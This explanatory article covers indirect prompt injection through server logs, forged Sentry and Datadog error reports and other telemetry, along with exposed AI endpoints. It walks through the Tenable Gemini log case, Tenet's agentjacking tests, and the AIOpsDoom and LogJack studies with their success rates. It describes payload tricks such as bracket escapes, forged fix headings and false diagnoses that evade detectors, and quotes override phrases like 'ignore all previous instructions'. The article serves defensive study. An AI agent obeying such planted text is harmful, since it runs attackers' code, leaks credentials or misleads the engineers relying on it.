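# Prompt injection through logs and search histories, and exposed AI services: how the attacks work and what limits them

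## How can text that an AI system reads become an instruction?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of one from its user or its operator (whoever set the system up). The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or the usual kind of programming error. Language models receive instructions in the same form as the other text they read, and companies now connect them to email, web pages, shared documents and server logs (records that servers keep of their own activity), all of which can contain text written by strangers.

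A simpler weakness often accompanies this one. Some operators leave the AI service itself reachable from the internet without a password, so anyone who finds the address can use it.

### What the model has in front of it

The words a person types to an assistant are only part of what the model receives. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to a "working memory". The model can draw only on this text and what it learned in training.

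Ordinary software fills this window before the model runs. The operator's standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, usually come first. For example, the operator might tell the assistant that it works for a certain shop, should be brief and must not discuss other customers. The software then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest request, and anything it has fetched to help with that request, such as a web page, search results or part of a server's log. Earlier turns stay in the window, so a page that the system fetched ten minutes ago can still affect its current answer.

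The developer sees these items as separate messages, each labeled with a role (system, user or assistant), but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes openly downloadable models, explains that a template joins the messages and inserts special control tokens to show where each speaker begins. These markers are a convention that the model learns in training. Two chat models built on the same base model use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. Whether the model answers a message also depends on these markers. If the software omits the one that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue writing the user's message instead, according to the guide.

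### How output turns into action

A model that only writes text can mislead its reader, but it needs tools to send an email or delete a file. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." It outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, ordinary program code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

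OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the same exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request along with a list of available tools.
2. The model answers with a tool call.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends a second request, now with the tool's output added.
5. The model gives its final answer or calls another tool.

When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns a call to the weather tool with "Paris" as the argument. The application looks up the temperature and sends it to the model along with all the earlier text, and the model writes the answer the user sees. An agent is a language model that can call tools in this way and act on the results. Its tools might include a browser, a shell (a program that executes typed commands) or a cloud provider's control interface. An agent may repeat this process many times for one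 request.

The tool's output typically returns as a plain string, in a format the developer chooses, and the model interprets it. If the tool fetched a web page, a stranger's words are now part of the text from which the model produces its next tool call. Outsiders' words can also enter through tool descriptions, which OpenAI's software places in the system message, the operator's part of the context window. This is harmless when the operator writes the descriptions, but many agents now use tools from outside parties, who supply the descriptions too. Agents get these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes MCP as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems.

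Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in such descriptions to extract data from an agent. Chu argues that each design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more opportunities. The survey covers 116 papers and traces every attack it found on the tool layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which means roughly that the system gives a party authority it should not have. Chu sorted the papers alone, without a second reader to check the coding, so a result this neat warrants some caution.

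### The missing boundary

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) states the problem in one line of notation. Let *p* be the prompt that describes the task, *d* the data, and *F* the model. The system computes

*F*(*p* ‖ *d*)

where ‖ means string concatenation, the joining of two pieces of text end to end. In the paper's example, *p* tells the model to act as an expert software engineer, inspect a bug report and fix the relevant issues, and *d* is the bug report. Whoever files the report chooses *d*. Nothing in the operation prevents that person from writing a second task there, and the model then has two tasks in front of it.

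A developer can mark where instructions end and data begins with a delimiter, a role label or a written warning that what follows is only data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markers as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. A marker influences how the model interprets the text, but other cues can outweigh it.

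In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how much role tags and writing style each affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles, then trained a small classifier, a "role probe", to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the trace that the tags leave. Next they took messages that real users had written to chatbots and relabelled them as tool output. If the tags alone determined the role, the probe would have classified nearly all of these messages as tool output. Across four models, it still gave user text a probability of 76 to 88 percent, and never gave tool output more than 20 percent. The user-like style of the messages affected the models' internal representation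 of the role more than the label did.

The same probe helped to predict which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues planted the same request, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the framing around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 percent of the time when the probe rated the request least like user text and 70 percent of the time when the probe rated it most like user text. The request was always the same, so its content cannot explain the difference. However, the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

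Models do not obey every command they read. In a separate test of 100 attacks, Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary planted command succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time against all the models but one, a small open model that obeyed in 26 percent of cases. These figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, as each study defines it. A hard boundary would keep the rate at zero however the attacker worded the command. Current models have some learned resistance that varies with the wording, and researchers dispute whether further training can make that resistance complete.

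### Why the comparison with SQL misleads

Security engineers already knew this confusion of instruction and data from an attack called SQL injection. Most applications query their databases in the language SQL. A carelessly built website pastes a visitor's text straight into an SQL command, such as one that looks up a customer by name. A visitor can then type characters that end the name and start a new command, which the database may run. In bad cases, this lets an outsider copy or alter the whole database.

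The remedy is the parameterised query. The application sends the database engine a command with a blank in it, and passes the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The engine can only look up or store that text, because it has already parsed the command.

A similar repair may not work for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison between the two attacks dangerous, because engineers who know web security will assume that prompt injection has the same kind of solution as SQL injection. The NCSC had once encouraged the comparison itself. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the agency had said prompt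 injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future".

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that prompts a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that asks for an interview, and the model acts on it. The attack resembles SQL injection, but a database engine can process commands and values separately, which is how parameterised queries prevent injection. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore sees the usual defences, such as detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions over data and marking the data as data, as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

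He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore thinks designers should try to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few were protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

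David C argues from how the models work that prompt injection *may* never be fully mitigated. A model that predicts the next token could still learn to respect labels very reliably. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists several attempts at firmer protection, including separate typed regions within the context, attention mechanisms (the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another) that track where text came from, and outside policy software that decides which content may authorise an action. The difficulty is making the labels effective "rather than merely decorative". David C's practical point still holds, though. A parameterised query protects against every possible input, and a developer who assumes that a language model deployed today offers a similar guarantee will be wrong.

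### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the conversation, perhaps to divert an application from its purpose or to make it reveal its hidden system prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker places the instruction in data that the model later reads on behalf of another user, who has done nothing unusual and may never see the text.

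*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. The paper classifies the ways an instruction can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a web page that a search later retrieves, or send it by email. A user can unknowingly paste it in with text copied from the attacker's site. A short first instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper then sorts the possible damage into existing computer security categories: theft of information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

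The researchers built mock applications on OpenAI models, with invented emails and search results, and also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, so the researchers put instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own machine, where no member of the public would be exposed to them. Instructions that Bing Chat's filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from the page. In most cases, they continued to affect its responses for the rest of the conversation. One planted instruction was only to get the user's name without raising suspicion. The model generated the small talk without a script, moving from tomorrow's weather to the user's work and then to whether the user, who had said he was a journalist, wrote under his real name. It seems that an attacker can give the model a goal without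 specifying how to achieve it.

These demonstrations, on systems from early 2023, show that the route exists, but the paper reports no success rates. One demonstration was weak because instructions hidden in a code package could influence the programming assistant GitHub Copilot much less inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues found no effective mitigation to recommend at the time.

### Write, read, act

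In an indirect injection, the attacker writes to a source, the system reads the source, and the system's output or tool call does the harm. Chu points out that an attacker may install the payload, the hostile text inside otherwise ordinary data, weeks before it takes effect.

One example is a log, the running list of events that a program keeps, such as page requests and failed payments. Telemetry is the broader term for what software records about its own operation. It includes logs, error reports, metrics such as response times, and traces, which follow one request through several programs. Engineers increasingly ask AI assistants to read telemetry because there is far too much for people to read themselves.

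In an invented example, a museum takes bookings for school visits through a form on its website. In the box for the number of pupils, a stranger types a polite note asking whoever summarises these records to mention that the museum café sells excellent lemon cake. The server accepts only a number there, so it refuses the booking and logs an error with the time, the name of the box and the rejected text. The stranger has no account at the museum and no access to its AI system. But correctly rejecting the booking put the note in the museum's log, which is now poisoned, though very mildly.

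The next morning, an engineer asks the log assistant why some bookings failed overnight. The model calls a log-search tool. The application runs the search and adds the error records, along with the note about the cake, to the context window after the operator's instructions and the engineer's question.

Then the model writes its summary. It may treat the note as one more bad value and report that somebody typed a sentence into a number box, which is true and useful. Or it may treat the note as an instruction and end the summary by recommending the café. That would probably be harmless, but if the note blamed the failures on planned maintenance, the engineer might stop looking for the real cause. If the assistant can also restart services or change settings, this step can be a tool call that no person sees beforehand. The damage depends on what the system can reach. The developer Simon Willison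 calls one especially risky combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

Good database practice would not have protected the museum. If the museum had kept the log in a database and written to it with parameterised queries, the queries would have stored the stranger's sentence safely and exactly as typed, and the model would still have read it.

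### Open to writing, open to use

The museum's trouble began with a source that strangers could write to. Letting strangers use a service is a separate fault. An endpoint is a network address where a program accepts requests, and most AI models run behind one. An AI service's endpoint is exposed if outsiders can reach and use it without proper authentication (proof of who they are).

If the museum ran its log assistant at a public address with no login, the stranger wouldn't need to put a note in the booking form. They could ask the assistant directly for last night's error records, or have it write essays all day at the museum's expense. Using someone else's AI service or credentials without permission, at the owner's cost, is called LLMjacking. A properly enforced login would stop the stranger from using the assistant directly, but it wouldn't prevent the lemon cake attack, because the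 engineer who triggers that attack is allowed to sign in. Closing the booking form to the public would keep the stranger's text out of the error log, but anyone could still use the assistant at its public address.

An installation can be both vulnerable to prompt injection and exposed to strangers, and each fault can make the other worse. A stranger who can use an exposed agent can type injections directly into it and try to misuse its tools on any system they can reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is relevant to both faults, because an MCP server passes outside text to an agent and can itself be a network service left unsecured. The MCP project's blog lists stricter authorisation among the changes in the release candidate for the version of the standard dated July 28, 2026. This governs who may connect to a server, but the text that an authorised server returns still goes into the same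 context window as everything else.

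## How do attackers put instructions into logs that AI tools read?

A public server logs the requests it receives, including text that the senders chose. Each request from a browser includes a line called the User-Agent header, which gives the browser's name and version. The server doesn't check whether this line is true, so a person who sends the request from a short script can write anything there, and many servers accept thousands of characters. The server typically logs the header along with the requested address, which the sender also chooses, even if no page exists there.

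Login pages often record the username from a failed attempt, so someone without an account can write to the log by failing to log in. The servers that answer lookups for a company's domain may log each requested name, including names a stranger has invented. Domain names leave little room for a payload, because they hold at most about 250 characters and normally no spaces. Error messages leave far more room, and programmers often include the value that caused the failure, which is how the note about lemon cake got into the museum's log.

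All of this is worth keeping. The User-Agent can show that a fault affects only one version of one browser, a run of failed usernames can show that someone is guessing passwords, and the rejected value lets a programmer reproduce an error. A log without any text from untrusted people would be nearly useless for investigating an attack. Logging software can escape special characters (mark them as plain text) so that they don't break the log's format, but the words stay readable.

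### A phishing link in Google's log summaries

The security company Tenable used the User-Agent header to plant instructions for Gemini Cloud Assist, the AI assistant in Google's cloud platform. Tenable first described the attack publicly in a March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. *The Trifecta*, its fuller account from September 2025, also covers two other Gemini flaws involving search history and web browsing.

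Cloud Assist explains log entries and recommends what to do about them. Tenable's researchers noticed that it worked from the raw text of the logs, so they tested whether it would follow an instruction in that text. They created a mock victim with a cloud function, a small program that runs on Google's servers whenever a request reaches its address. They sent the function a request with a prompt injection in the User-Agent header. Cloud Logging, Google's log store, recorded the header like any other.

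Playing the victim, the researchers reviewed the logs with Gemini's help. The summary contained the attacker's message and a link to what SecurityWeek describes as a Google phishing page. (A phishing page tricks people into giving up their passwords.)

A victim could trigger the attack by pressing a button labelled "Explain this log entry". In *Read Between The Logs*, a talk at a cloud security conference, Matan (2025) said that the button passes the entry to Gemini inside an automatically written prompt. A general question could also work. In one of Tenable's examples, the victim asks Gemini why an app fails for some users, which would make Gemini search the logs. The victim wouldn't need to select the poisoned entry or even know that it existed.

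The payload also exploited the format of the log. Each field in a log entry has a name and a value, with punctuation marking where the value ends and curly brackets around groups of fields. Tenable's text began with the punctuation that closes the User-Agent field and the brackets around it, followed by the instruction. In the prompt, the instruction therefore appeared to be outside the log entry, although it was still part of the supposed browser name.

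The trick resembles SQL injection, except that the brackets could only act as a cue to the model. Tenable says the brackets made Gemini read the injection instead of treating it as part of the log entry. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the framing of a planted request strongly affects whether a model complies. But Tenable published no comparison without the brackets, so it's hard to say how much they contributed.

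The interface made the attack harder to notice. Cloud Assist shortened the prompt details it displayed, so the user had to expand a section called "Additional prompt details" to find the planted text. Shortening is sensible because log entries are long, but it meant that an engineer saw a summary with a link in Google's own interface and had no particular reason to look for the attacker's text.

Tenable reported the flaw on December 19, 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February and said on March 5, 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries no longer contain working links. If the model writes one, the user sees the raw text, including the full address, so an attacker can't hide a malicious address behind harmless-looking text. This stops the attack Tenable demonstrated, but as Tenable describes it, the change affects only what the interface displays. The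 assistant still has to read log entries to explain them, so planted text might still distort a summary, for instance by giving a false cause for an outage. Tenable observed that Gemini sometimes refuses to answer when it detects an injection, which may prevent some of these cases.

Tenable's demonstration through the logs ended with the phishing link, but its write-up describes a more serious attack that "should be possible". Gemini had permission to use the Cloud Asset API, an interface that lists what a customer keeps in Google's cloud. A planted instruction might make Gemini list all public assets, or search for mistakes in access permissions, and put the results into a link. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker's server would receive the data.

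Tenable inferred this from the permissions and doesn't report having done it. The attack would require Gemini to carry out several steps correctly, while the phishing demonstration only required it to repeat a message. The advisory's warning that attackers "may execute unauthorized actions or gain elevated access" also goes beyond what Tenable demonstrated. Tenable rated the flaw a medium risk, and Google's change removed the working link that the asset scenario depended on.

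The attack could have reached many customers. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service where an outsider can plant text this way, including virtual machines, load balancers and storage. The attacker has to be able to reach the service over the network but doesn't need permission to use it. An attacker could send the same text to thousands of services without choosing a victim, then wait for somebody to ask Gemini a question.

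### A forged error report for coding agents

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security described an attack on coding agents, which can run commands as well as write summaries. The attack, which Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls "agentjacking", used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software.

When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page can send Sentry the error message and a record of what led up to it. To do this, the code needs a Data Source Name (DSN), an address that also serves as a key to the company's Sentry project. The code runs on visitors' computers, so any visitor can find the DSN in it. Sentry describes this as safe in its documentation, which seems reasonable for the DSN's original purpose, because the key lets its holder submit reports but not read them.

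The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website and uses it to report an error that never happened. The attacker writes the whole record, including the message, the tags and the supposed history of the crash, whereas the stranger in the museum's log controlled only one value in a genuine error record. Sentry processes the fake record like any other.

According to The Hacker News, Tenet's researchers put Markdown, a simple notation for headings and other formatting, into the error message and some field names of a forged error report. Sentry's MCP server, which passes reports to agents, returned the forged parts in a form that looked identical to Sentry's own template. They included a recommendation to run a diagnostic command, placed under a heading for the resolution.

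Nothing more happens until a developer makes a routine request for an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the errors through MCP, finds what looks like advice from Sentry and runs the command it contains. The command downloads a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and runs it with the developer's privileges. The package can read whatever the developer can, which often includes keys to cloud accounts and private code.

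Tenet used its own package in its tests, which the blog essay *Agentjacking* (2026) describes step by step. The package checked for credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the version-control program git, examined the VPN setup, and sent its findings to Tenet's server. It reported whether credential files existed, but a criminal's package could have sent their contents.

Tenet's claim that the attack is "invisible to every security control" goes too far. Firewalls and the security software on the developer's computer look for unauthorised behaviour and find none, because each step is something the developer or the agent is allowed to do. But a company that already let its developers' machines connect only to approved network addresses would probably have stopped Tenet's test. Forkast reports that this ordinary network control is the main protection in Agent-JackStop, a free set of protective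 settings that Tenet also released. It blocks both the download of the hostile package and the message back to the attacker. Many companies don't restrict machines this tightly, since developers download packages all day.

### What Tenet tested, and on whom

The 85 percent success rate and the count of 2,388 exposed organisations are Tenet's own figures, and Tenet had a commercial interest in the result. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's commercial launch on June 17, eight days after the date on Tenet's post about the attack.

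Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a valid DSN that would accept forged errors. According to the essay *Agentjacking*, 71 of them had sites among the world's million most popular. A DSN is public by design, so the figure measures how many organisations a stranger could send a fake report to. The attack also requires a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, and the count doesn't show how many of the organisations have one.

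Published accounts disagree about what the 85 percent figure measures. The Hacker News links it to tests against more than 100 organisations. *Agentjacking* gives it as the share of attempts that succeeded across more than 100 instances of three coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Forkast applies it to Claude Code alone, and separately reports the hundred or so agents as the result of several "validation waves".

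Forkast's version seems to fit the test best. Tenet's package contacted Tenet's server when it ran, so the company could count the agents that obeyed. An agent that read the fake report and ignored it would have sent nothing. Unless Tenet could detect those refusals another way, it could calculate a success rate only where it controlled the agents as well as the fake reports. The 85 percent figure would then be weak evidence of how often agents at real companies obey.

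The figure of 100 is also uncertain because sources count different things. Tenet's summary counts "100+ agents", but TechSpective (2026) reports agents at more than 100 organisations, which could be a larger claim. Hackread's *Agentjacking* also counts organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. Hackread says the validation period ended on June 17, after Tenet's post, so Tenet may have updated its figures after publishing.

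It is also unclear whether these organisations agreed to take part. Tenet's summary describes "controlled testing" and doesn't mention consent. The same sentence that mentions the testing reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* refers to "over 100 real-world targets".

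Tenet appears to have sent forged errors to real companies' Sentry projects and waited for their developers' agents to read them. "Controlled" would then describe the package rather than the participants. If so, Tenet ran code on the machines of people who hadn't agreed to it and collected some information about their credentials, though it may have had permission that its summary doesn't mention. Whether the developers had agreed matters for the evidence as well as the ethics, because unsuspecting developers using their usual settings make a more realistic test than volunteers who have prepared a machine.

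Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the agents ran the payload even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. It doesn't say how often this happened, so the result is hard to compare with controlled studies.

### Why Sentry declined a root fix

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, 2026. According to Hyrax (2026), Sentry's leadership replied the same day. They acknowledged the issue but declined to fix its root cause, which they called "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's payload. This account comes from Tenet, and the essay *Agentjacking* notes that Sentry had issued no statement by mid-June.

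The quoted phrase doesn't spell out its reasoning, so we have to infer it. Sentry accepts reports from strangers because crashes happen on strangers' devices, and a browser can't easily prove that a crash was real. A secret key wouldn't help, because the company would have to publish it in the same web page. Sentry also can't just ban instructions from error text, because many genuine error messages include a command for the programmer to run.

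Tenet reaches a similar conclusion in its own post, attributing the flaw to the models and not to a misconfiguration "that can be patched away". It concludes that the agent's runtime, the environment in which the agent acts, is "the only place left to stop it". Tenet sells agent security, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the difficulty of telling forged reports from real ones.

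The case against Sentry's filter is stronger. Tenet objects that blocking one string stops only one version of the attack. An attacker can change the wording or formatting and try again.

Sentry also had options between filtering out one string and stopping every attack. The forged advice was convincing partly because Sentry's MCP server returned it in the same form as real advice. The server could remove headings and code formatting from text that outsiders submit, or always present that text so that it can't be mistaken for Sentry's own. Google made a comparable change when it stopped displaying working links in log summaries. Changing the format might have a substantial effect, given how much framing mattered in the tests by Ye and colleagues. Some forged reports would still get through, so it's fair to call the problem "not defensible" if the goal is to stop every attack, but Sentry could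 still make attacks less likely.

### The reader's permissions

Almost anyone could have sent the text used in both attacks. Sending a request to a public cloud function requires no credentials, and the Sentry attack requires only a key that the target publishes on its website. An employee of the target then triggers the attack by asking an AI tool an ordinary question, perhaps long after the attacker sent the text.

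The attacks differ mainly in what the tool could do next. Cloud Assist wrote a summary, and the victim had to click a link and enter a password before the attacker gained anything. The coding agent could run the attacker's program itself. Tenet says the developer only had to make a normal request to investigate Sentry errors. Agent-JackStop makes the agent ask for approval before every command, which suggests that at least some of the agents Tenet tested didn't already do so.

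Tenet published further attacks of this kind in August 2026, calling them "ghostjacking". One used Cloudflare, whose services include a firewall for websites. According to SC Media, the attacker only had to trigger a 403 error, the response a server gives when it refuses a request. Blocking the request made the firewall log it, including the attacker's text, and an agent could read that log later.

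Another attack used Datadog, a monitoring service that issues public keys much like Sentry's. SC Media reports that Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in web pages' source code and response headers. Such a key let the researchers write a log entry with a fake error and a fake fix. After reading the entry, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, executed a malicious package.

Attackers can also exploit agents that manage a company's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how Tenet used an organisation's own agents to reroute its web and email traffic around the firewall. The magazine repeats Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but SC Media mentions only six confirmed Fortune 500 companies with a "potentially susceptible" Cloudflare setup.

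Tenet also had one AI agent devise an attack on another, according to SecurityWeek. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and the attacking agent tried again until the target complied. Tenet ran the test in a laboratory, using two separate sessions with memory switched off. The test shows that a persistent attacker can search for wording that works, but it doesn't measure how often the search succeeds. The search would be harder for an attacker who writes to a stranger's log, because they wouldn't see the refusals.

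Removing a tool's ability to run commands helps only if no other tool acts on its output. In the follow-up attack on Sentry, Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read the forged report first. SecurityWeek reports that Seer repeated the fake fix as its own recommendation, and that the attacker's code ran when the fix passed to a coding agent that trusted Seer. A rule telling the coding agent to treat error reports as untrusted might not have applied, because the fix now came from Sentry's own product.

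## How often do poisoned logs mislead AI agents in tests?

Tenet's figure of 85 percent is hard to interpret because published accounts disagree about which agents the company counted. Three other studies produced firmer numbers because the researchers set up both the logs and the AI systems and could count failures as well as successes. Their percentages can't be compared directly, because a success can mean that an agent recommends a harmful repair, that it runs a planted command, or that an AI security analyst overlooks an intrusion.

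### A false diagnosis

Some companies use agents to investigate faults in their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). Typically an alert starts the agent, which reads the telemetry, works out a cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIOpsDoom, an automated attack on such agents. AIOpsDoom is designed for someone who can use the target's public website but has no special access and knows nothing about the AI system behind it.

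AIOpsDoom first surveys the target from outside, for instance to learn which web server software it runs. A crawler then records the requests that the site makes when someone uses it, for example to log in or add an item to a basket. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to cause errors, repeats these requests with the payload in each field that a visitor can change, including headers and cookies. It also requests pages that don't exist, with the payload in the address.

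The fuzzer tries to trigger errors because error records usually include the rejected input, as the museum's did. It tries every field because an outsider can't see which ones are logged. For every 100 requests, it produced about 75 poisoned records in a social network, 22 in a hotel-booking site and five or six in an online shop.

The errors can also start the agent. In the main tests, an alert started it once the application had returned more than 100 errors in a minute. An attacker can therefore trigger the agent by sending enough bad requests, whereas Tenable's and Tenet's attackers had to wait for an engineer to ask a question.

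The payload has two parts, a cause and a repair. In one example, the attacker plants text claiming that pages are missing because the web server doesn't support the current encryption setup, and recommending an upgrade from a new software source. The missing-page errors are real because the attacker has just requested hundreds of such pages, but the explanation is false and the attacker controls the software source. The text never tells the agent to disregard its instructions, and instead offers what looks like the cause and repair the agent is looking for.

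Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to reach a goal by an unintended shortcut. To see how much the false diagnosis mattered, they replaced it with ten standard prompt injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, each followed by the harmful repair. None worked, although the false diagnosis had succeeded every time against the same combination of application, agent and model. In more than half the runs, the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures.

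Filters had the opposite problem. The researchers ran every line the agent read through one of three prompt injection detectors. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15 percent. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text. The detectors look for text written to take over a model, but a false diagnosis reads like ordinary maintenance advice, so a filter would need a way to detect that the advice was wrong.

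### Ninety percent, and where it failed

The researchers ran the attack in AIOpsLab, a test environment with three demonstration applications: SocialNet, AstronomyShop and HotelReservation. They used two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash also supervises the workflow and uses lessons from past failures. Each design ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. The researchers tested each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and repair five times, for a total of 180 trials.

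A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair. Another OpenAI model judged whether the two matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The attack succeeded in 162 trials, or 90 percent.

| Setting | Successful trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
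| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| ReAct agent | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash agent | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |

The agent design made almost no difference, but the newer model recommended the attacker's repair somewhat less often. Flash with GPT-4.1 still recommended it in 82 percent of trials. Its best result was on HotelReservation, where it did so in nine of 15 trials.

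HotelReservation was harder to attack mainly because its telemetry recorded an outsider's text only in requested web addresses, where codes replace spaces and punctuation. These codes garbled the payload, and the agent often ignored it.

The final version of *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, sorts the failures by cause. In four of AstronomyShop's five failures, the payload never reached the agent, because that application produces so much other telemetry. Across all three applications, the agent recognised the attack in only about four failed runs. (This count includes 13 failures for HotelReservation, whereas the 2025 table implies 11. The difference would lower the overall rate by about one percentage point.)

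The researchers also tried agents that checked the system on a schedule, without an alert. With Flash and GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

These rates measure how often the agents recommended the repair, which a person or another program might still reject. However, the agents sometimes made the repair more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's diagnosis, so an engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct.

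The test environment also favoured the attacker because the applications had no faults of their own, which left the agent with only the attacker's errors to explain. In a working company, the agent might also find evidence of a real fault, and the main tests can't show how often it would accept that evidence over the planted diagnosis.

### Removing strangers' words

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' words from the telemetry before the agent reads them, without trying to judge whether they are hostile. This is possible because telemetry is repetitive. A failed login produces the same sentence every time, apart from the username, the time and a few other values.

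Before deploying the agent, the operator runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer against the application, with a unique harmless word in place of the payload. If the word appears in a record, an outsider can put text there. A language model then writes a template for that kind of record that separates its fixed parts from its variable ones, and AIOpsShield marks the variable parts that contained the test word as untrusted.

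When the agent later retrieves telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link 40 failures to one user. Human engineers can read the original records. At the museum, the log assistant's input would show that the box for the number of pupils had received an invalid value, but it would not include the note about the café.

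The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

That perfect result needs some caution, because the defence found the untrusted fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack used to find its entry points. If the crawler missed a field, the attack would have missed it too, so the test didn't cover inputs that an attacker finds but the defender overlooks. Pasquini and colleagues admit that such an input would bypass the defence, but they think it unlikely after a thorough setup, since the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually can't.

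They also admit other limits. The automatically written templates may be wrong, so they recommend human review. Some telemetry may have too little structure for any template to match. AIOpsShield also does nothing about text that reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

Removing information could make an agent worse at its job, so the researchers gave Flash 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference is negligible, but Flash failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence, so only the other seven could have shown a drop in performance.

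The tasks involved two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depended on what a visitor had typed. If an unusual input causes a crash, the engineer may need to see that input, which the method would replace. The method also seems poorly suited to a service like Sentry, where an outsider can write nearly the whole error report, so replacing every untrusted value would leave the agent with little to read.

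### Commands that agents copied

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how often an agent would run a planted command itself, which the 90 percent figure doesn't show. The test used 42 texts stored in Amazon's cloud, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. Thirty-two contained a planted command, and ten were harmless controls. The agent had tools for reading the texts and running commands, but the test software intercepted each command before it could do anything.

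Some of the planted texts were blatant, with phrases like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others imitated a company's own procedures. For example, one error message about missing permissions cited a numbered operating procedure and gave a command that would grant the program much wider access. A third group split the command across several lines or hid it in structured data.

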